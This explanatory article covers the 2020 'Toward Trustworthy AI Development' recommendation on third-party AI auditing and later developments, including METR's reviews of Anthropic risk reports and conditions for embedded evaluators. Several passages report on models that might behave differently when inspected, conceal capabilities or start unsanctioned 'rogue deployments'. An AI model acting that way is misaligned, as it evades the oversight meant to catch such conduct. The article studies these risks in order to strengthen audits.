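# The third-party auditing recommendation in "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (Brundage et al., 2020)

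## What did the report recommend, and what problem was it meant to solve?

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020) examined how people outside an AI company could check the company's claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy. The first of its ten recommendations concerned third-party auditing, in which an independent outside body checks how an AI developer behaves or whether the developer's statements about its systems are true. The report proposed a task force to work out how auditors could do this and who would pay them.

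By then more than 80 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published ethics principles for AI. The principles were not binding, and outsiders usually could not tell whether a company followed its own. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told a conference panel in December 2019 that he had read one of the OECD's AI principles to some engineers, who said the wording would not change how they did their jobs, according to VentureBeat's *AI researchers propose bias bounties to put ethics principles into practice*. Brundage and colleagues drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust the technologies, norms, laws and institutions behind an aircraft maker rather than its publicity about safety. AI had little of this in place.

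### Origin and authorship

The report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, with 35 participants from universities, industry laboratories and civil society. Jingying Yang of the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil society groups, helped host the workshop, according to the Partnership's *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development*. Specialists then drafted the parts they knew best. The original subject was trust in AI development as a whole, but after reviewers' comments the contributors narrowed it to the checking of claims because they lacked the expertise for the rest. Outside reviewers read portions of the text, but the full report was not formally peer reviewed.

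The title page lists 59 people from companies (OpenAI, Google, Intel), universities including Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Montreal, and think-tanks and non-profits. Ten of them gave OpenAI as an affiliation, including two of the five lead authors, Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger. A third lead author, Jasmine Wang, did part of the work while at OpenAI. The audits would cover OpenAI, and its involvement may have helped to produce a recommendation that commits no developer to anything, but the document doesn't show whether it did. OpenAI announced at the time that it would look to adopt several of the ten mechanisms, but didn't name them. Brundage has since left the company and founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits of the leading laboratories, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

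The long list of names is limited evidence of agreement, because only the five lead authors necessarily endorse everything in the report, according to a note on the title page. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" also states that fewer than a third of the workshop participants were women and that people of colour were under-represented. It expresses a wish for more participants from low-income communities, more people with disabilities, and a wider range of countries, politics and religions.

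Four of the report's ten recommendations concern institutions: third-party auditing, red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws), bounties for outsiders who report bias or safety problems, and sharing information about AI incidents. Three concern software: audit trails (traceable logs of a system's development and operation), interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), and machine-learning methods that protect personal data. The other three concern hardware: security features in AI chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding for academics to get enough computing power to test companies' claims.

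Haydn Belfield, another of the lead authors, worked at CSER, a Cambridge research centre. In its announcement, *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms*, he argued that almost all developers want to act responsibly, but that it had been unclear what they could concretely do. That premise leads naturally to a set of voluntary tools, which are less effective against a developer who would rather not be open.

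### Claims that outsiders can check

Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true. The definition does not require mathematical proof. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but most claims about AI development can only be shown to be more or less likely.

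"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" gives examples of promises by AI developers, some much easier to check than others. One is a promise to follow the data-usage rules that the company has specified, which someone with access to the company's records could test. Another is a promise to act in line with society's interests, and it is hard to say what evidence would refute it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that narrow properties are easier to verify, while the public mostly cares about broad ones. For example, a developer can demonstrate a score on one measure of safety much more easily than safety in general. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation deal with this problem by writing assurance cases, which are documented arguments that use evidence to support a broad claim.

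When claims about an AI system cannot be verified, users and regulators may rely on an untrustworthy system or reject a trustworthy one. A developer that cannot check whether its competitors really test their systems also has reason to suspect them of cutting corners, and therefore a reason to do the same. Brundage et al. feared a "race to the bottom" of this kind, and hoped that developers would feel less pressure to cut corners if they could check one another's conduct.

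Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. Some material may contain commercial secrets or personal information, or may help somebody misuse a system. But a company that wants to avoid scrutiny can give the same reasons, and outsiders cannot easily tell the difference. Self-reporting does not help much, because the company decides what to include and benefits from a favourable picture.

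Under the recommendation, a company gives a third-party auditor privileged and secured access to its private material. The auditor checks the company's claims against that material and can report whether they are accurate without releasing it. Outsiders then don't need to see the evidence themselves, but they do have to trust the auditor. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* therefore says that auditors need sufficient information about the system and strong reputational and professional incentives to tell the truth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) follows the same reasoning and includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of an audit.

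### What counts as an audit

In the 2020 report, auditing is a structured process in which somebody assesses an organisation's present or past behaviour against relevant principles, regulations or norms. It becomes third-party auditing when the auditor is external to the organisation and independent of it. The authors took finance and air travel as precedents, and noted that auditing in each had adapted to its industry. They thought that auditing could take at least four forms:

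- An independent body audits developers, with government-backed power to police and punish them.
- Auditing takes place entirely within government, with several agencies involved.
- A private expert organisation, or a group of them, carries out the audit.
- The developer audits itself and then publishes the results, or some of them.

Self-audit with publication does not meet the report's definition of third-party auditing, because the auditors work for the organisation under audit. The list covers auditing in general but appears in the section on third-party auditing, so a quick reader could mistake all four items for third-party audits. A company that publishes selected findings from an internal review could claim to have done one of the four without solving the original problem, that the company controls what outsiders learn. Internal audits can catch faults before release and improve a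 product. But outsiders do not see them as credible or independent, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), which draws on earlier research.

The report also leaves open who may hire private auditors, though it requires them to be independent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines the terms more strictly. It calls an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires it, and "third-party" only if the organisation does not. Regulators, journalists and non-profits can qualify as third parties under that definition, but an expert firm paid by the developer cannot, however independent its staff may be. Whether the private auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose would qualify therefore depends on how they are paid, a question the report left to the task force.

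### A task force to research the options

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommends that "a coalition of stakeholders should create a task force to research options for conducting ...".

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" recommends only a task force to research third-party auditing. It does not call for mandatory audits or propose a design for an auditing system. Elsewhere in the same list, it states that developers "should run" red team exercises and "should pilot" bounties. For auditing, it recommends research first, on the grounds that nobody had yet established techniques and best practices for auditing AI systems. It mentions developers, civil society organisations and policymakers as participants, but it does not set a deadline, propose a budget or make any particular organisation responsible for convening the task force.

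"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" suggests what the task force should study. The task force could explore which domains or applications to audit first. Elsewhere, the paper's section on auditing mentions autonomous vehicles and medical AI, which auditors could examine for safety and security, and search engines and recommendation systems, which they could examine for harmful bias. The task force could also devise ways for auditors to handle sensitive intellectual property. It would have to balance standardisation against flexibility, since a fixed procedure makes audits easier to compare but may go out of date as the technology changes.

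The recommended research also covers how to fund auditing. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" lists the audited companies, large firms in the industry and taxpayers as possible payers, without choosing among them. It also raises the problem of how to start a process that could later sustain itself. It favours joint research because one auditing process might serve many laboratories and countries, although it warns in an appendix that cooperation between competing laboratories can raise antitrust issues.

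Brundage and colleagues also set auditing apart from the other nine mechanisms by calling it a "meta-mechanism", meaning that auditors could assess the quality of other safeguards. If a developer claims that a red team has tested its new system, for example, an auditor could look into how thorough the testing was. The report's discussion of computing power includes another example, in which an auditor notices that a company has more computing power available than it reported using on the audited project, and so uncovers relevant activities that the company had not disclosed. Auditing can also depend on other mechanisms, since the auditor in this example needs reliable measurements of computing power, which were the subject of a separate recommendation.

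### The regulatory market

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" describes in some detail one possible source of funding, the regulatory market proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020). Clark and Hadfield also co-authored the auditing report, and both had ties to OpenAI. In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators, and every company in the industry must buy the services of one of them. The private regulators decide how to reach the outcomes and compete for customers on cost and efficiency. The government tests their results and can suspend or revoke the licence of any that fall short, which is meant to stop them from competing by being lenient.

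Clark and Hadfield use self-driving cars as an example. A private regulator might require access to the vehicles' data and use machine learning to find behaviour that makes accidents more likely. The government would track accident rates and judge whether any one regulator's customers' cars were crashing too often. Besides auditing, private regulators could impose requirements and collect fines. The scheme addresses the funding question by making developers pay for oversight and not letting them opt out.

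Brundage and colleagues name Exida, the private company Adelard, and the UK's nuclear regulator as examples of bodies that could do such work. Heidy Khlaaf, a co-author, worked at Adelard.

A regulator that needs customers may go easy on them. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares the arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop for the agency that would give them a good rating. Defenders of the market reply that the government can withdraw a lax regulator's licence. Weil answers that a government with enough expertise to catch lax regulators would have much less need for licensed regulators. He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. He concedes that premiums would not reflect the most extreme catastrophes.

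Clark and Hadfield anticipated much of this. They discuss the rating agencies as a warning, and they accept that the system can only be as good as the government's capacity and willingness to oversee it. They reply that a government would have perhaps five or ten private regulators to watch, when it might otherwise have a thousand companies. That would reduce the government's workload, but it would not provide the expertise that Weil has in mind. Their numbers also fit an industry with many firms better than one with a handful, and they acknowledge that two or three developers could hardly sustain a competitive market of regulators. In *Regulatory Markets*, a later version of the proposal, Hadfield and Clark (2023) concede that such markets will not work in all circumstances.

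How the government pays the regulators matters as well. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theoretic model in which each private regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection methods, and AI companies observe that choice before deciding whether to develop safely. A flat government payment does not encourage that investment, because careless regulators receive it too and have lower costs. A bounty for each unsafe company caught also gives regulators little reason to invest, because a good regulator deters unsafe behaviour and then has nobody to catch and no bounty to collect. In the model, it works better to pay regulators unless the government discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. This result depends on a simplified market in which careless regulators catch nobody, and it again assumes that the government can spot the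 misses.

Legislators have nonetheless taken up the idea. Weil describes a pilot scheme in Connecticut and a bill in the US Congress. In *Chapter 426*, the Virginia General Assembly ordered a study, due by November 2026, of licensing for independent verifiers.

Brundage and colleagues concluded that regulation would be necessary to make developers produce evidence for their important claims. An auditor can show that a claim is false without having any power to make the company correct the problem, and the people whom a system harms often lack that power too. The recommendation did not depend on a regulatory market. However audits were funded, they wrote, auditing by private bodies should be "a complement to, rather than a substitute for, governmental regulation".

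## What would auditors need, and what stood in their way?

To check a developer's claims, an auditor needs access to private information, a method for judging it and a reliable record of what the system did. The public also needs a reason to believe the auditor, and somebody has to pay for the work. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues saw an obstacle to each. They left most of the solutions to the proposed task force, but elsewhere in their report they described engineering methods and technical tools that could help.

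### Secure access to private information

Developers withhold information to protect trade secrets and personal data and to prevent misuse, and each of these calls for different precautions from the auditor. A contract that forbids the auditor to share a trade secret may be enough to protect it. Personal data concerns people such as patients or job applicants, who have no say in a contract between the developer and the auditor. If criminals could misuse a model, every extra copy is a risk, even if the auditor who holds it is honest.

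Brundage and colleagues therefore looked at ways for outsiders to test a model without receiving a copy. Encrypted computation lets a model run while both it and the data stay encrypted. OpenMined, an open-source community, was planning a service in which one party would supply a model, another would supply data, and the two would obtain a prediction without seeing what the other had supplied. An auditor could use such a service to run their own test cases on a developer's model. However, encryption requires more computing and communication. Some of the same authors later wrote, in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), that third-party auditing was well placed to use encrypted computation.

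A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that protects a program and its data even from someone who has broken into the rest of the machine. iPhones keep face-recognition data in one. Brundage and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained an image-recognition network inside an enclave. Training was only slightly slower, at 12.9 minutes per pass through the data compared with 12.3 outside, and the network was only slightly less accurate, at 90.8% compared with 92.4%. But enclaves existed only for general-purpose chips, and developers increasingly used specialised chips for their largest models. Every new chip design would need its own investment in security. Researchers had also found ways to break into some enclaves.

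Both tools suit narrow questions, such as how often a model makes a certain kind of error. They are much less useful for finding out whether managers ignored a warning before a release, because an auditor would have to read internal messages and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues did not specify how much information would be enough. Later proposals define levels of access in more detail.

### Methods and standards

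Even with full access, an auditor in 2020 had no established procedure to follow. Brundage and colleagues described mathematical proofs about machine-learning systems as at an early stage. One difficulty is that a model may behave differently in use than in testing. They expected auditors to come to rely on interpretability research, but warned that a clear explanation of a model's behaviour can be wrong, and that the error is hard to catch when nobody knows the true explanation. An auditor who relied on a wrong explanation would give people unfounded confidence in the system.

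The task force was also supposed to balance standardisation against flexibility, because a checklist written for medical software would be of little use for a search engine. Brundage and colleagues suggested borrowing from industries that had already faced this problem, where engineers standardise the structure of a safety argument and leave the choice of evidence open.

Engineers set out such an argument in an assurance case, for example to show that a nuclear power station is safe. Regulators often require one and issue a safety certificate only if the argument satisfies them. Many assurance cases in aviation, nuclear power and defence follow a framework called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which has three elements:

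- A claim is an assertion about a property of the system or of a part of it. Engineers usually break a broad claim into narrower subclaims. A claim that they assert without justification is an assumption.
- Evidence is the material that supports a claim. It can come from the design, the development process, past experience, testing or mathematical analysis.
- An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. It may be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative, and in engineering the authors of the case have to state it explicitly.

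The explicit argument is the most useful part for an auditor. A developer might conclude that its system is safe because it passed 10,000 tests. In a CAE document, the developer must also explain why passing those tests means the system will be safe in use, so an auditor can dispute the explanation as well as the test results. By 2020, researchers had begun to apply CAE to AI systems, and Uber's self-driving car unit had used a similar framework, Goal Structuring Notation, for its safety case.

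The claims, arguments and evidence (CAE) framework does not specify how much evidence is enough. A developer can also write a tidy assurance case for its own system that omits the main risk. Regulators in other industries usually arrange for independent experts to challenge the case, and third-party auditors would do this for AI.

### Audit trails

Auditors need an audit trail, a log of records they can examine. Brundage and colleagues proposed that this log could start when the developer decides what problem the system should solve, continue through design, training and use, and extend to the analysis of any accident. Developers could already record code changes, training runs and every output of a model, but they had no agreement about which of these records to keep and in what form.

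Commercial aircraft carry flight recorders that capture several types of data every second, so investigators can reconstruct a crash without relying on the airline's account. Brundage and colleagues had a similar use in mind for AI and mentioned the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents involving self-driving cars.

A flight recorder covers only operation. For records of design and testing, "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" cites IEC 61508, a basic safety standard that many industries require, including nuclear power. Under such standards, engineers document how the safety requirements for the whole system lead to the requirements for its software, then to the software's design, and finally to the tests. An assessor can trace any requirement to the test that checked it, or find that there was no such test. Nobody had yet written an equivalent standard for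 AI. It would be harder to write because a machine-learning model learns much of its behaviour from data, and the design documents may not mention that behaviour.

Brundage and colleagues say that developers must trade off considerations including efficiency, completeness and resistance to tampering in keeping logs. A company that logs every output of a popular system must store an enormous amount of data, much of it personal. It can save money by logging only a fraction, but then the auditor sees only what the company chose to log. A company could also edit an ordinary log before the auditor arrives. Software that tracks versions of documents helps with this, and Brundage and colleagues mention a proposed project, Verifiable Data Audit, that was meant to give outsiders confidence in logs of how an organisation uses data. Stronger protection against tampering costs more and can make personal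 data difficult to delete later.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" makes a separate recommendation on audit trails. It recommends that standards bodies work with universities and industry to write audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI, and publish them free of charge. Many technical standards are available only for a fee, which might prevent a journalist or a small charity from finding out which records a developer was supposed to keep. This recommendation is narrower than the one on third-party auditing because it covers only safety-critical uses, and a hiring system can do serious harm without being safety-critical in the usual sense. EU law has since required logging for a wider range of systems.

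### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a company sells software that screens job applications. It claims that the software's wrongful-rejection rate, the share of qualified applicants it rejects, differs by at most 2 percentage points between groups A and B. The company supports the claim with a sample it picked itself, and an auditor then obtains the full log.

| Qualified applicants rejected | Group A | Group B | Difference |
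|---|---|---|---|
| Company's sample | 60 of 500 (12%) | 65 of 500 (13%) | 1 point |
| Full log | 600 of 5,000 (12%) | 750 of 5,000 (15%) | 3 points |

The claim holds in the sample but not in the full log. In CAE terms, the sample was the company's evidence, and its argument depended on the unstated assumption that the other applicants were like those in the sample. The company may not have cheated, since a random draw of 500 applicants from group B would include 65 or fewer rejections about one time in ten. But samples of this size were too small to support the claim, because the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points either way.

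The auditor needed the full log and needed to know that no entries were missing. One way to check is to ask the employers who use the software how many applications they sent and compare that with the number of entries in the log.

The auditor also had to establish which version of the model made the decisions. If the company updated the software halfway through the year, the log covers both versions, and the one on sale may be better or worse than the average of the two. Brundage and colleagues describe remote attestation, in which a computer uses a protected secret key to sign a measurement of the software it is running. An outsider can check the signature to confirm the version. The company would have to store these signatures as the decisions were made, because a signature produced during the audit proves only which version is running then.

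Nobody can calculate the two rates without knowing which group each applicant belonged to. Some employers don't ask, and some applicants prefer not to answer. If the people who leave the question blank have a different rejection rate from the rest, the comparison is misleading. Group membership is also sensitive personal data, so the auditor again needs secure access.

The hardest part is deciding who was qualified. Rejected applicants never do the job, so nobody can observe how well they would have done it. The auditor could ask experienced recruiters to grade the applications again without seeing the software's decisions, but the recruiters may also be biased, and the result can depend on their judgement. If they decide that 150 of the 750 rejected applicants in group B were not qualified, the rate for group B falls to 600 of 4,850, or 12.4%, and the company's claim holds.

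Confirming the claim would not show that the software is fair, because a difference in wrongful-rejection rates is only one of many measures of fairness that researchers have proposed.

### Honest auditors

Brundage and colleagues hoped that reputation would help keep auditors honest, as it does in financial accounting, where companies prefer to hire auditors whom investors find credible. This works only if people find out about bad audits. When a company collapses soon after a clean financial audit, people ask what the auditor missed. But if an auditor had accepted the hiring company's sample, probably nobody would have noticed, because each applicant sees only their own rejection. Keeping the developer's information confidential also hides the auditor's mistakes.

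Auditors can reduce the problem by publishing their results, as independent auditors in other fields commonly do. Brundage and colleagues point to Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products independently. Consumer Reports can buy a car or a washing machine and test it without the manufacturer's consent, but an AI auditor who needs training data or internal records depends on the developer's cooperation, or on a law that compels it.

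Brundage et al. also discussed licensing, which would require auditors to complete a standard course of training before practising. They doubted that one licence could cover a field with so many methods and applications. An expert in attacks on image-recognition systems, for example, may know little about discrimination in hiring. They suggested that a licence for a narrower specialism might work better, such as one for adversarial machine learning, the study of such attacks. However, training mainly addresses competence. A fully trained auditor can still go easy on an important client, and the threat of losing a licence deters this only if the licensing body can detect it.

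Brundage and colleagues also wanted governments, civil society and others to hold auditors accountable, but did not explain how these groups would do so without seeing the confidential material.

### Money

Who pays an auditor affects its independence. If the audited company pays, as it would in a regulatory market, the auditor has a reason to please it. If large companies in the industry fund the audits together, smaller competitors may suspect that the auditors favour those companies. Public funding avoids both problems, but auditing then has to compete with other public spending.

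Brundage and colleagues noted that lessons from an audit could help many laboratories, including those in other countries. This is a good argument for auditing, but it makes funding harder, since whoever pays for the first audits gets only part of the benefit. Auditing is also hard to start because experts have little reason to train as AI auditors before there are customers, and developers have little reason to hire auditors without a track record.

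Some tests also need a lot of computing power. By 2020 some models were too large to run on a single computer, and a tester may have to run a model many times to measure how often it fails. Brundage and colleagues recommended public funding of computing power for academics, which would help with this cost but would not pay for months of work inside a company.

### Antitrust

Developers that cooperate on auditing may also break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Brundage and colleagues explain in an appendix that US courts have consistently refused to accept safety as a defence for conduct that harms competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that price competition between engineers was dangerous. The appendix nonetheless concludes that competing laboratories can work together if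 they follow the right procedures, and cites federal guidelines from 2000 on the benefits of collaboration. The government withdrew those guidelines in December 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), and was revising them in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Using an outside auditor avoids some of the risk because companies can show their secrets to the auditor and not to one another, according to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*.

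The antitrust concern is still current. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The case is about the pace of development, not auditing, and the law may be more lenient on auditing. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for safety cooperation, though many wanted official guidance. One thought a standards organisation could address safety under existing law, while another warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that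 shut out competition.

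## How have later proposals and practice filled in the design?

The 2020 report left open what auditors should examine, how much access they needed and who should pay them. Later authors proposed answers to some of these questions, and outside evaluators have since tried some of the proposals inside companies.

### Proposals from 2021 to 2026

Twelve researchers summarised and updated the 2020 report in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*. They said auditing can build trust only if developers that fail an audit face meaningful consequences. They also wanted protection for auditors who raise concerns.

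The same article summarised a proposal by Falco and colleagues (2021) for independent audits with three elements: independent assessment of risks in advance, standardised audit trails, and independent checks that a developer follows guidelines and regulations. The risk assessment gives the auditor more to do than check a developer's claims, which may be few. The auditor can also investigate dangers that the developer never mentioned.

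The 2020 report had asked only for "sufficient" information. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues were more specific. They argued that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which only lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs. They called for white-box access, which lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it, and "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. For example, if a model has learned to refuse dangerous requests, black-box tests may produce only refusals, but an auditor who can retrain the model can find out whether it still has the dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could work through secure remote connections or on the developer's premises, so that the model would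 not have to leave the company.

Brundage, by then head of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led a much fuller proposal in January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*. It defines auditing as verifying a frontier developer's claims about safety and security and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards. Besides the products on sale, auditors would examine how the company uses its models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety, which testing a released chatbot would reveal little about.

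The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. Kahn's article on AVERI's launch described AAL-1 as similar to the outside testing that laboratories already commission, with limited access. AAL-4 would be "treaty grade", reliable enough to support an international agreement. Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They do not yet propose AAL-3 or AAL-4 as a general requirement, partly because the necessary techniques are not ready.

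One reason is the "Volkswagen problem", as Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) called it in *Scaling Laws*, an interview for the legal publication Lawfare. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An AI developer might also prepare for an inspection, and a model might behave differently during one. An audit that supports a treaty must be reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, while auditors can trust the company more in a lower-level audit.

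The 2026 proposal covers only frontier developers, whereas in 2020 Brundage and colleagues had in mind AI systems of every kind, including medical software and search engines. They gave most attention to individual claims, while the later proposal would have auditors examine the whole organisation. The 2026 paper also sets out a specific design, where the 2020 report listed options for research.

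The 2020 report listed fairness and privacy among the claims that outsiders should be able to check, but the 2026 definition mentions only safety and security. The hypothetical hiring software in the previous section would probably fall outside that definition, since its maker might not be a frontier developer. An audit of a frontier company could still uncover discrimination, but the auditor would not have to look for it.

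*Frontier AI Auditing* describes a system that does not yet exist. It calls for many more auditors, stronger incentives for companies to take part, and standards high enough to keep audits from becoming a box-ticking exercise. Rozenshtein and Brundage discussed insurers, large customers and investors as possible sources of pressure. For instance, an insurer could refuse to cover a developer that had not been audited, which would give developers a reason to seek audits even where no law required them.

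### METR's check of an Anthropic claim

The most detailed public examples of outside checks come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on goals that its developers did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" previously (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

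Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, much as engineers do in an assurance case. One is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and another is that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Two more concern the chance that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. An outsider can therefore accept the overall rating but dispute some of the reasons for it.

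METR did this in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, concluded that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If they are right, the risk could rise as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

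The reviewers had read the internal version of Anthropic's report. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is close to what the 2020 report proposed that auditors do.

However, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal report to work from, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". In the hiring example, this would be like reading the company's full account of its evidence without examining the log. Anthropic could also have redacted or vetoed the review. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but if Anthropic had blocked the review, the public would never have seen it.

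METR had reached a similar verdict in an earlier review (METR, 2026) of Anthropic's February report, which argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

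### More access, and more redaction

METR's access has varied widely between projects. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted report and an internal review, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. METR later acknowledged that its practices would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review.

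METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" that ran without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. In September, METR (2026) made a smaller, preliminary assessment of one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and in the autumn it began a much deeper assessment at Anthropic.

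| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Companies' control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February to March | Their most capable internal models, with the models' raw reasoning, and private information about use and monitoring | Could redact private information or leave the pilot silently, but could not veto the report |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, a staff interview and ten working days of access to the model | Anthropic could review and edit the summary |
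| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could redact or veto the review |
| Research speed-up at Anthropic, November | The private risk report and extensive other private data | Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

The November project concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August the company had told the public that the effect was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasted this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative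 than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but only someone with the private figures could see how close the estimate was to two.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

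The 2020 design requires the public to trust an auditor about secret evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

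### Whether companies act on outside findings

An accurate audit achieves little if the developer ignores it. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Casper and three co-authors looked for public signs that developers had responded to evaluations. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them.

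The researchers classified a minority of these, 211, as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might describe a safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met stricter criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

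The study counted a change as a response only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. The 86% of serious problems with no counted response may therefore include some that companies repaired quietly. Companies may have good reason to keep some repairs quiet, for example if a description would help attackers, but outsiders then cannot tell a quiet repair from neglect, which is the problem the 2020 report was meant to solve. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying repairs, modelled on sectors such as food, transport and finance.

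### Conditions for embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improved its models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company to verify that it kept its commitments. Leaders of several other companies also supported embedding outsiders. Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out the terms they thought necessary in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Brundage signed it, as did the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It has five conditions:

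- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier companies do not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
- **Range of expertise.** Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different specialisms, and lets them reveal where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
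- **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The redaction process has a time limit and protects only certain interests, such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
- **Protection from retaliation.** A company cannot punish evaluators for unflattering results, for example by suing them, and their funding does not depend on its approval.
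- **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems and data as senior employees who assess similar risks, and can talk to relevant staff one to one.

The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of how to write such conditions into agreements. It lists METR's pilot and work by two other evaluators, Transluce and SecureBio, as early uses. Many of the signatories work for evaluation organisations and would benefit from more demand for their services, although the conditions would also restrict whom they could work for and how.

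A month later Anthropic partly met these terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. It stated that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions.

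### Objections and replies

The letter forbids payment that depends on the findings but still allows a developer to pay its evaluator, so the old worry about paid auditors remains. METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 without payment, but it still depends on Anthropic in some ways. METR acknowledges on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and tokens (the units in which companies measure model use), which it uses in its research.

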